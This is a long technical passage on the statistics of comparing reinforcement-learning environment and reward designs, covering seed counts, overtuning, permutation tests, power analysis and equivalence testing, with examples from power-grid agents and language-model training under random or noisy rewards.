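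The bonus and the extra penalty both create a jump in the reward, so removing only one might change little. The engineer should also try removing both.

*Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) describes a more thorough method called ablation analysis. It starts from the default configuration, tries each remaining change, keeps the one that improves performance most, and repeats until it reaches the target configuration. The order in which changes are kept ranks their importance. With nine changes, this means testing 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 configurations, or 450 runs with ten seeds each. The database study saved time by predicting most scores with a fitted model. Keeping the best result at every step favours lucky runs, so an engineer should confirm the top-ranked changes with new seeds.

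### New seeds and new test data

A search favours configurations that got lucky, so an engineer needs new runs to measure how good the chosen configuration is. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much difference using new runs makes when tuning a learner's settings. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The score is the number of steps this takes, up to 500, so lower is better.

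They tuned PPO with three search methods, then trained agents with each winning configuration on ten new seeds. The table shows some of the results for random search and for DEHB, an evolutionary method that tries many configurations in short runs and runs the best ones for longer.

| Search method | Tuning seeds per configuration | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
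| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |

With one tuning seed, DEHB found a configuration that appeared to need 71 steps, but on new seeds it needed 341, with a standard deviation of 183 across repeated searches. Using more tuning seeds closed the gap between tuning and new seeds for random search but not for DEHB. Because the figures are noisy, the table is better evidence that large gaps occur than of which method is best.

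Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, publishing both lists, and treating the baseline the same way. Comparing a new method's scores on its tuning seeds with the baseline's scores on new seeds favours the new method.

Wolgast's retraining largely avoids this problem. The search had never scored the averaged designs themselves, only the five configurations behind each one.

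A configuration can win because it happens to suit the validation data. Testing it on new data protects against this error, but new seeds alone do not, because the advantage would recur with every seed tested on the same data. This chance fit to the validation data is the main cause of the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues measured. Wolgast's test data rules out the error, but it comes from the same grids, so it doesn't show how the designs would perform on another grid.

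### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how much the best reward function depends on the learner. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% per step. Its true score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which it isn't hungry.

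A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, to train ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the reward functions by the agents' true scores, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again.

The rankings had a Kendall's τ of between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that 56% of pairs of reward functions have the same order in both rankings, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

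Seed noise explains some of this, because repeating the experiment with the same settings would also change the ranking. But Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and the discount factor still made a large difference. With one reward function, agents went without hunger for about 6 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99 and about 47 when it was 0.8. These scores cover all of training, so some reward functions may have scored poorly only because agents learned slowly from them.

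They then trained agents on 107 reward functions with four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN (a variant of DQN). τ between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and was highest for PPO and A2C, which are closely related. DDPG and SAC are also related, so Wolgast's designs might transfer less well to an algorithm such as PPO than they did to SAC.

The most extreme case also shows why new seeds matter. Over ten runs, one reward function gave 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference remained but shrank by nearly half, probably because Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward function for its extreme results.

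#### Thirty experts

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Each person tried about four reward functions on average.

Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least when food and water were in adjacent corners. They retrained agents on each person's reward functions with DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 people (68%), a rejected reward function beat the submitted one by a set margin with at least one algorithm. In one case, agents trained with DDQN went without hunger for about 28 steps per episode using the rejected reward function, compared with 0.2 using the submitted one.

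The 68% may be too high. The margin was only 4 steps per episode, and a typical person had about three rejected reward functions, each tested with three algorithms. That makes about nine comparisons per person, any of which could have counted as overfitting by chance.

The other main finding, that 16 of the 30 people (53%) submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task, doesn't depend on seeds. A reward function was wrong if, in at least one layout, the policy that earned the most reward was not the one that best avoided hunger. One person gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the policy that earned the most reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

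A design with a loophole that rewards the wrong task might look good in a search with short runs, because the agents haven't yet discovered the loophole. Longer training can make the design perform worse, because the agents get better at the wrong task.

### Different implementations of one algorithm

Two programs that implement the same algorithm can also give different results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five popular implementations of PPO trained on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs with three of the implementations beat a professional human player, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with the other two. The developers of one of these two traced its poor results to a misleading code example.

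The three better implementations still differed significantly on nine games, compared with about three expected by chance. One cause was that the original implementation allowed longer episodes than the other two, an environment design decision hidden in the software. On the game Atlantis, the original averaged 2.09 million points, while the others averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. When Hundal and colleagues gave it the same episode limit as the others, its average fell to 0.85 million. The new limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games.

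They also repeated parts of an earlier study of DDPG on HalfCheetah with a different implementation, and two of the three conclusions they checked changed. The earlier study had found that agents learned best when the rewards were not rescaled, but in the repeat, no scale was clearly better than another. However, five runs per setting may have been too few to detect a real difference.

An engineer who switches to another implementation should retrain both the chosen design and the baseline with it, because comparing new runs of one with old scores of the other would mix the effect of the design with the effect of the software.

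### Choosing one design for several algorithms

An engineer who expects to change algorithms could look for a design that works with several. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to hyperparameters by requiring each algorithm to use the same values on every task.

Researchers ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with each combination of settings, and used the results to simulate 10,000 smaller studies. With three runs per combination and settings tuned separately for each task, the simulated studies ranked the algorithms incorrectly 7% to 54% of the time, depending on the task. Even with 30 runs per combination, the ranking was wrong 22% of the time on one task.

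In the alternative method, each study again used three runs per combination and task, but chose one combination for all six tasks and evaluated it with 250 runs. All 10,000 studies ranked the algorithms correctly by their average score. Pooling the tasks helps because each combination's average covers 18 runs instead of three, and only the chosen combination needs the longer evaluation. However, an overall ranking is easier to get right than a ranking for each task, and the rankings on individual tasks still varied between studies.

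For the power grid, an engineer could train agents on every environment design with both DDPG and SAC. To put the scores on a common scale, the engineer would convert each one to its percentile among the results for the same algorithm, then choose the design with the highest average percentile and retrain on it with new seeds.

A good average score can hide a failure. In the benchmark, the best shared settings for one algorithm made it perform worse than random actions on two of the six tasks. Judging each design by the worse of its results with the two algorithms would guard against this.

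Two algorithms may also be too few. When Patterson and colleagues chose settings on only two of the six tasks, the rankings varied widely between simulated studies, even with 100 runs per combination. After searching with both DDPG and SAC, the engineer would need a third algorithm, such as PPO, to test whether the design transfers to one it wasn't chosen for.

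## Reward and prompt design for language models, tested with up to 32 seeds

A language model can learn by reinforcement whenever a program can check its answers, as with arithmetic or code. The model writes several responses to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the first and third responses become more likely and the other two less likely. The prompt is the agent's observation, the response is its action, and a limit on length ends the episode. The reward rule and the wording of the prompt are therefore environment design decisions, and an engineer can change either without changing the problems the model ultimately has to solve.

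A reward rule can look useful just because any training changes the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared correct rewards with random ones, where a coin flip decides whether each response gets a reward of 1.

### Correct and random rewards

Their main model was OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its original training. The model was first pre-trained on mostly web text, then mid-trained on a smaller, more task-focused collection.

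Mao and colleagues trained each of 37 checkpoints with four seeds using correct rewards and eight using random rewards. Each run lasted 500 updates, with four responses per question. They tested every model on the same 200 held-out arithmetic word problems. The table shows four of the checkpoints, labelled by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had already trained on.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Correct rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best seed |
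|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

The effect of the reward rule depends on the starting model. The early checkpoint learned almost nothing with either reward, while the correct reward made a difference of 75 points for the checkpoint from the end of pre-training.

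The 40.3% in the third row is much less certain. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%, so the mean has a standard error of about 12 points. This checkpoint also had the largest mean gain of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, so luck probably contributed to its rank. Average changes under random rewards across those 12 ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

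Random rewards can produce such different results because their effects cancel only on average across runs. Any sequence of coin flips is as likely as its opposite, which would push the model the other way. But each run gets only one sequence, and its effects can add up to a large improvement or a collapse.

The random runs also had an extra term in their training objective, with a weight of 0.01, that the correct runs lacked. This term probably doesn't explain the large gaps, because five other runs that included it all passed 50% accuracy at some point, even though Mao and colleagues gave them correct rewards for only the first 50 updates.

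The scoring rule matters more. It accepts a correct number even when the response ignores the requested answer format. Fifteen of the random-reward runs ended at 50% or higher under this rule, but all of them fall below 50% under a stricter rule that requires the format.

### Two checkpoints trained on the same responses

Researchers disagree about why random rewards help, and each explanation calls for different controls. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a public benchmark, but did little for a Llama model or harmed it. It attributes the gain to the Qwen model having memorized answers. Mao and colleagues made memorization less likely by generating new problems from templates, although OLMo-2 had seen similar problems during mid-training.

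Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses for the coin flips to reward. To test whether this explanation was sufficient, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same responses. The earlier checkpoint was from the end of pre-training, and the later one was from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 questions, and coin flips assigned the rewards. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses.

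They repeated this 16 times with new responses and new coin flips. Within each repetition, the two checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same rewards, and their trainable weights started from the same values. The training also left out the limit on each update that GRPO takes from PPO. Shao and colleagues had suggested that this limit caused the gains.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain (points) |
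|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

In the second row, the best run accounts for nearly all of the mean gain; the other 15 gained 0.4 points on average. Nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting accuracy, and the median final accuracy was 11.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gain, based on the t-distribution, is −6.8 to 15.8 points.

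Mao and colleagues planned six tests before the experiment. For each set of responses, they compared the two checkpoints' gains, the number of runs that gained more than 10 points, and the size of the change in either direction. Only one test remained significant after correction. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint changed more in 13 of the 16 pairs and less in two, with a corrected p-value of 0.044. This supports the claim that the later checkpoint reacts more strongly to training, but not the claim that it improves more.

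Some evidence suggests that it improves more when both learn from the later checkpoint's responses. Its mean gain was 10.7 points larger, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0. The planned test gave a p-value of 0.21 because it counted only which checkpoint gained more in each pair, not by how much.

Even the starting scores depend on how the scoring program extracts answers. OLMo-2 sometimes answers a question and then invents another, and the program can take a number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the later one's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. With this scoring, random rewards usually made the earlier checkpoint worse, so its small changes in the table don't mean training had little effect.

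### The mean and the best seed

To test the effect of the prompt, Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training and replaced every training question with random tokens. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve the math problem and the labels for the question and answer, while the other consisted entirely of random tokens. They trained 32 seeds on each set with random rewards, then tested all the models on real questions with the usual prompt. The checkpoint's accuracy before this training was 20.5%.

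| Final result | Instruction kept | Random tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Best seed | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Mean | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Worst seed | 0% | 14.5% |
| Runs that gained more than 10 points | 4 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Runs that ended at 5% or lower | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The instruction adds 45.5 points in its best seed, but its mean effect across seeds is a loss of 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.7 to a gain of 3.0.

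The mean score estimates what an engineer can expect from one run. The best score shows that a result is possible, but not how often it happens, and it tends to rise as the experimenter adds runs. The next table shows the expected best score for smaller random samples of the 32 instruction runs.

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 16 | 58% |
| 32 | 68.5% |

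The design is the same in every row, so comparing the best of eight runs of one design with the best of four of another favours the first even if the two are equally good. Mao and colleagues plot the best seed in their main charts, with eight runs for random rewards and usually four for correct ones, and acknowledge that the maximum depends on the number of seeds. The imbalance favours random rewards, so it can't explain why correct rewards did better.

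A claim that a design decision improves training therefore needs the mean score, preferably with the scores of the individual runs. The best score is relevant only if the engineer plans to train several models and keep one. Even then, the comparison should use the expected best score from the same number of runs for each design. With four runs, the expected best score is 35% with the instruction and 22% without it, so this engineer would do better with the instruction.

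Picking the best model also requires questions with known answers, and those answers supply the information that random rewards leave out. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits of this information.

The instruction made the results more variable. Accuracy changed by an average of 12.6 points with it and 1.1 points without it, and the change was larger with the instruction for all 32 seeds. The spread across seeds was about 16 points with the instruction and 1.7 points without it. At these spreads, detecting a five-point difference between the means would take about 83 seeds per prompt, compared with Verma's 16.

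The instruction may not be the only cause. The prompts made entirely of random tokens excluded digits and words such as "solve", which the random tokens in the other prompts could include. Models trained without the instruction also had no practice with the kind of prompt used in the test.

### Flipping the signs of paired differences

The p-value for the difference in the size of the changes is 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰. It comes from an exact permutation test on paired seeds, which works as follows:

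1. For each seed, subtract one design's score from the other's.
2. If the decision had no effect, the two scores in a pair could just as easily have been the other way round, so each difference could have had the opposite sign. List every possible pattern of signs. With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ.
3. Calculate the mean difference for each pattern.
4. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

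In another of Mao and colleagues' tasks, OLMo-2 reads facts about invented people and cities, then answers questions such as where someone's teacher lives. The comparison at the 2,937-billion-token checkpoint has only two pairs. The two seeds scored 99.0% and 98.5% with correct rewards, and 0% and 2.0%, respectively, with random rewards. The differences are 99.0 and 96.5 points, with a mean of 97.75.

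The four sign patterns give means of 97.75, 1.25, −1.25 and −97.75. Two of the four are at least as far from zero as the observed mean, so the p-value is 0.5, even though the gap is almost the largest possible on the scale.

The original pattern and its exact opposite always count, so the p-value can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a proof and traces the test to statistician Ronald Fisher's 1935 work.

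| Paired seeds | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A result at the 0.05 level therefore needs at least six pairs, and with only six, every difference must be in the same direction. The prompt comparison reached the smallest p-value possible with 32 pairs. A one-sided test halves these minimum values, but the experimenter must choose the direction in advance. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), which compares ways of training neural networks, used seven pairs for its main tests, so its one-sided p-values could go as low as 0.0078, compared with 0.125 for three pairs.

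Mao and colleagues' appendix contains many large gaps with high p-values. On the task with invented people, correct rewards beat random ones by 77.75 to 98.5 percentage points at ten of the 12 OLMo-2 checkpoints, each with a p-value of 0.5. A gap of 79.25 points on arithmetic with a newer model, OLMo-3, has the same p-value. In each of these comparisons, only two seeds had correct rewards. The main arithmetic experiment had four pairs per checkpoint, so none of its 37 comparisons could have been significant.

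Pairing also discarded useful data, because eight seeds had random rewards but the test used only those with a partner. At the checkpoint with 2,937 billion tokens, the highest of the eight random-reward scores was 23%. Of the 45 ways to choose two runs out of ten, only the actual choice gives a gap as large as the observed one, so an unpaired permutation test on all ten runs gives a p-value of 1/45, or 0.022. At the end of pre-training, the same test on the arithmetic scores (four runs against eight) gives 1/495, or 0.002. These p-values are approximate because the test treats runs that share a seed as unrelated.

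A correction for multiple testing requires more pairs. Mao and colleagues applied Holm's method within seven families of tests (290 tests in all), which they had chosen after seeing the results. One family has 53 comparisons of correct and random rewards, so its first threshold is 0.05/53, and even the clearest difference would need at least 12 pairs to pass. By contrast, the difference between the two prompts in the size of the changes passes a correction for all 290 tests.

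### Partial credit, turn limits and unreliable checkers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues compared three reward rules for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The exact-match rule gives 1 for an answer that matches the reference word for word and 0 for anything else. The partial-credit rule rewards words that overlap with the reference. The third rule also gives partial credit, with a minimum of 0.1 for a response in the correct format.

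They trained each rule with the same three seeds and tested the agents on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the benchmarks, for each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 updates. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward rule | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit with a minimum for format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
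| Partial credit | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

The exact-match rule came last with every seed, even though the test counted exact matches. If the rules were equally good, the probability of a particular one coming last all three times would be (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 0.037. However, this p-value is appropriate only if Jayadas and colleagues had predicted that exact match would come last, and they hadn't. Their pilot with a smaller model had suggested that a different rule would. They also report two fairer p-values, neither of which is significant. The first, 0.074, allows for exact match coming either first or last every time, and the second, 0.111, allows for any of the three rules coming last every time.

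The ranking also depends on how long training lasts. When each seed ran for its full length, the exact-match rule came last with only two of the three seeds. With seed 44, which trained longest, the exact-match score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, slightly above the score for the rule with a minimum for format. The exact-match rule may therefore slow learning without lowering the final score.

Jayadas and colleagues propose a plausible explanation for the slow learning. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. Early in training, fewer than 5% of responses were exact matches, so with five responses per question, at least 77% of the groups would contain no correct answer. Partial credit can still distinguish a nearly correct answer from a badly wrong one. However, they did not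 record how often rewards within a group were identical.

The environment also limits how many searches a search agent can make. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) trained larger search agents with four methods and varied this limit. Allowing more searches in testing than in training never raised a score by more than 0.3 points. The agents had little use for the extra searches, since even with a limit of 32 they averaged about four or eight, depending on the method.

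In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied rewards between fully correct and random. They trained a model to write short Python programs, using unit tests to supply the reward. For a chosen share of the questions, they reversed every test result for all responses, so programs that failed a test got credit for passing it. When the share is 50%, the test results are no more informative than coin flips.

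They used three to six seeds per setting and scored the models with the correct tests. Accurate rewards gave an average score of 89.0%. The score fell by less than one point when they reversed the results for up to 20% of questions, by 2.0 points at 30%, and by much more at 40% or above. Reversing the results for a question reverses its effect on the model, so with 20% reversed, the average update points in the right direction at about 60% of its normal strength. With so few seeds, though, the 95% interval for the effect at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

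## What follows when an effect is not significant

Wolgast found that only two to five grid design decisions had a significant effect under each criterion. He cautions that the others may still affect performance, and that he might have needed more samples to show it. The statistical power of his tests indicates how likely they were to miss such effects.

### Power of the good-against-poor split

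Suppose that, on average, 70% of a problem's 20 good configurations include line loads, compared with 50% of its 80 poor ones. Then about 14 of the 54 configurations with line loads are good (26%), compared with 6 of the 46 without them (13%). This is a large effect, since line loads double a configuration's chance of being good.

If line loads had no effect, the difference between the two observed shares would have a standard error of √(0.54 · 0.46 · (1/20 + 1/80)) = 0.125. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if it exceeds 1.96 · 0.125 = 0.244, which is more than the true difference of 0.20. The observed difference varies around 0.20 with a standard error of √(0.7 · 0.3/20 + 0.5 · 0.5/80) = 0.117, so it exceeds 0.244 about 35% of the time.

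Pooling all five problems gives 100 good and 400 poor configurations, which makes the test much more powerful. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for 14 decisions.

| Share in good and poor groups | One problem | Five problems | Five problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 35% | 96% | 76% |
| 60% and 50% | 12% | 43% | 13% |

These figures assume that configurations are independent, but about half of Wolgast's configurations inherited settings from earlier ones. The figures suggest that if a decision doubles a configuration's chance of being good, his pooled tests would rarely miss the effect, but his tests on single problems usually would.

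Sorting configurations into two groups also discards information. If scores follow a bell curve, the 70% and 50% in the example correspond to a difference of about half a standard deviation between configurations with and without line loads. A t-test on the scores themselves would detect that difference in a single problem about 66% of the time. A few configurations with extremely low scores could distort the test, but using ranks instead of scores would limit their influence.

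### The smallest detectable effect

Experimenters can rearrange the formula for the number of seeds to find the smallest true difference that *n* seeds per design would detect 80% of the time:

Δ = 2.80 · σ · √(2/*n*) ≈ 4σ/√*n*

The t-test has a higher threshold when there are few seeds, so the smallest difference it can detect is larger. The table includes this correction and gives the smallest detectable difference for two earlier examples: the grid agents, with a seed spread of 2.08 euros, and Verma's language models, with a seed spread of five points.

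| Seeds per design | Smallest detectable effect, in seed spreads | Grid cost (euros per hour) | Language-model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

A non-significant result from three seeds is therefore weak evidence against a gain of five or even ten points.

This calculation needs an estimate of the seed spread, but it shouldn't use the difference observed in the experiment. Power calculated from that difference adds no information beyond the p-value. It is about 50% when the p-value is 0.05, and lower for every non-significant result.

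### Two reward objectives with three seeds each

*Why2Speak* trained a language model to reason about whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One objective rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus if the correct decision also depended on the model's reasoning, meaning that cutting the reasoning short changed the decision.

The dependence gap measures how much the content of the reasoning matters. Before this training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The gap was therefore 0.126. These are the gaps after training:

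| Reward objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

The difference between the means is 0.056, with a standard error of √(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) = 0.054. Welch's test gives t = 1.02 with 2.3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.27.

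That range is very wide for a model whose gap started at 0.126. The faithfulness bonus could have no effect, reduce the gap by more than 0.126, or increase it by twice that amount. *Why2Speak* states in a heading that such rewards do not improve faithfulness, but six runs are too few to show that. Its warning against comparing objectives with one run each is much better supported.

The data also give only weak evidence that the faithfulness objective is more consistent, even though all three of its gaps are positive and close together. If both objectives had the same spread across seeds and scores were normally distributed, the ratio of their sample variances would be at least this extreme about 13% of the time.

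If the true difference were 0.056 and the spreads matched those in the sample, detecting it with 80% power would take about 24 seeds per objective. Each run took two to three hours, so 48 runs would take roughly 100 to 150 hours on one machine.

### Seed spread in a 35-billion-parameter model

An effect can be real even if it is smaller than the spread between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught several open language models to reason in Greek. They trained a model with about 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range exceeded the effect of every change they made to the data or the training recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

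These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, rather than reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward rules, using the same single seed for each. They decided in advance to treat accuracy changes of up to 7.7 points as noise, although the variation between seeds could be larger or smaller during reinforcement learning.

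The range of three runs isn't a significance threshold either. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in these runs, two single runs would have to differ by 1.96 · √2 · 4.4 = 12.2 points for the difference to be significant. The 4.4 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Treating it as exact, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per recipe for an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2 points.

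Effects below 7.7 points shouldn't all be dismissed. In the same study, leaving out the training examples without reasoning raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and a permutation test on 15 separately trained models gave a p-value of 0.0008.

By contrast, they conclude that "data selection does nothing" because training on selected examples gave a score of 69.5% and training on randomly chosen ones gave 69.0%. These appear to be single runs. With a spread of 4.4 points between seeds, the 95% interval for the effect of selection would run from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 13. The experiment could therefore neither confirm nor rule out the gain of more than two points that they had predicted.

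The noise also depends on the metric. In the three runs that differed so much in accuracy, the model's reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long. The original model's median was 1,010 words, so a few seeds are enough to establish that fine-tuning shortened the reasoning.

### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is negligible or that the data are too noisy to reveal a meaningful one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to distinguish these cases. An experiment can show that a difference is probably too small to matter, but it can't prove that the difference is exactly zero.

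In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then tests whether the data contradict the assumption that the difference is at least δ in either direction. The starting assumption in an ordinary test is that there is no difference.

The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

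t₁ = (*d* + δ)/SE and t₂ = (*d* − δ)/SE

A high t₁ is evidence against a true difference of −δ or lower, and a low t₂ is evidence against one of +δ or higher. The two designs count as equivalent if both tests are significant at the 0.05 level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

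As an invented example, a grid engineer decides that a difference below 2 euros per hour doesn't matter. Agents that observe voltage angles cost 0.5 euros less on average than agents that don't, and both groups have a seed spread of 2.08 euros. The conclusion depends on the number of seeds:

| | 4 seeds per design | 20 seeds per design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.47 | 0.66 |
| p-value of the ordinary test | 0.75 | 0.45 |
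| 90% interval for the saving | −2.4 to 3.4 euros | −0.6 to 1.6 euros |
| Equivalent within 2 euros | Not shown | Yes |

The ordinary test is not significant in either experiment, but only the experiment with 20 seeds supports the claim that voltage angles make no important difference. With four seeds, the interval extends 2.9 euros to either side of the observed difference, which is so wide that the experiment would not have shown equivalence even if the two averages had been identical.

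Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a study with this problem. Knopov had compared two ways of training a model, with two runs of each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the study had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, it would have needed 12 runs of each for 80% power.

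Showing that a decision doesn't matter can take more runs than showing that it does. If two designs have the same seed spread σ and no true difference, testing whether they are equivalent within a margin δ takes roughly 17 · (σ/δ)² seeds per design for 80% power. If the true difference is half the margin, it takes about 50 · (σ/δ)². For the voltage angles, that means about 20 and 54 seeds per design.

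The result of an equivalence test also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text through parts of their networks. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the models' prediction error, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing the results could call the other five pairs equivalent or not.

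No universal rule exists for choosing the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain report feeling slightly better once their score changes by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. For an environment design, the margin can reflect drawbacks such as longer training. Wolgast and Nieße found that redundant observations made training about 30% longer, so an engineer could set the margin at the smallest improvement that would justify the extra time.

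A finding that designs are equivalent applies only to the conditions of the experiment. Knopov and Shvai point out that if every run uses the same test data, adding runs can't show that the designs are equivalent on other data.

### The Bayesian alternative

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a difference is too small to matter. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference was before the experiment, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. The experimenter also chooses a region of practical equivalence, such as −2 to 2 euros, which plays the same role as the margin.

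With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that voltage angles change the cost by less than 2 euros is about 76% with four seeds and 98.5% with 20. With four seeds, the engineer has some reason to believe that the difference is unimportant, but would be wrong about one time in four.

*A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) describes one of several decision rules, from the psychologist John Kruschke, which uses the range of most plausible values that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The experimenter accepts practical equivalence if this range lies entirely inside the region, and concludes that there is a meaningful difference if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the question stays open. For the voltage angles with 20 seeds, the range is −0.8 to 1.8 euros, which is inside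 the region.

*Time for a change* (2016) instead required more than 95% of the posterior probability to lie inside the region or on one side of it. It applied this rule to many pairs of classifiers. Of the 199 differences that a conventional test had found significant, the Bayesian analysis confirmed 142, found six too small to matter and left 51 undecided. It still reached 222 decisions overall, more than the conventional test's 199, because it could also show that two classifiers were equivalent.

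*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) suggests a default region of ±0.01 in accuracy for classifiers, and recommends showing how the results change with the region's width. The experimenter should also vary the prior, because the prior can strongly affect the results when there are only three or four seeds.

### Significant in one problem but not in another

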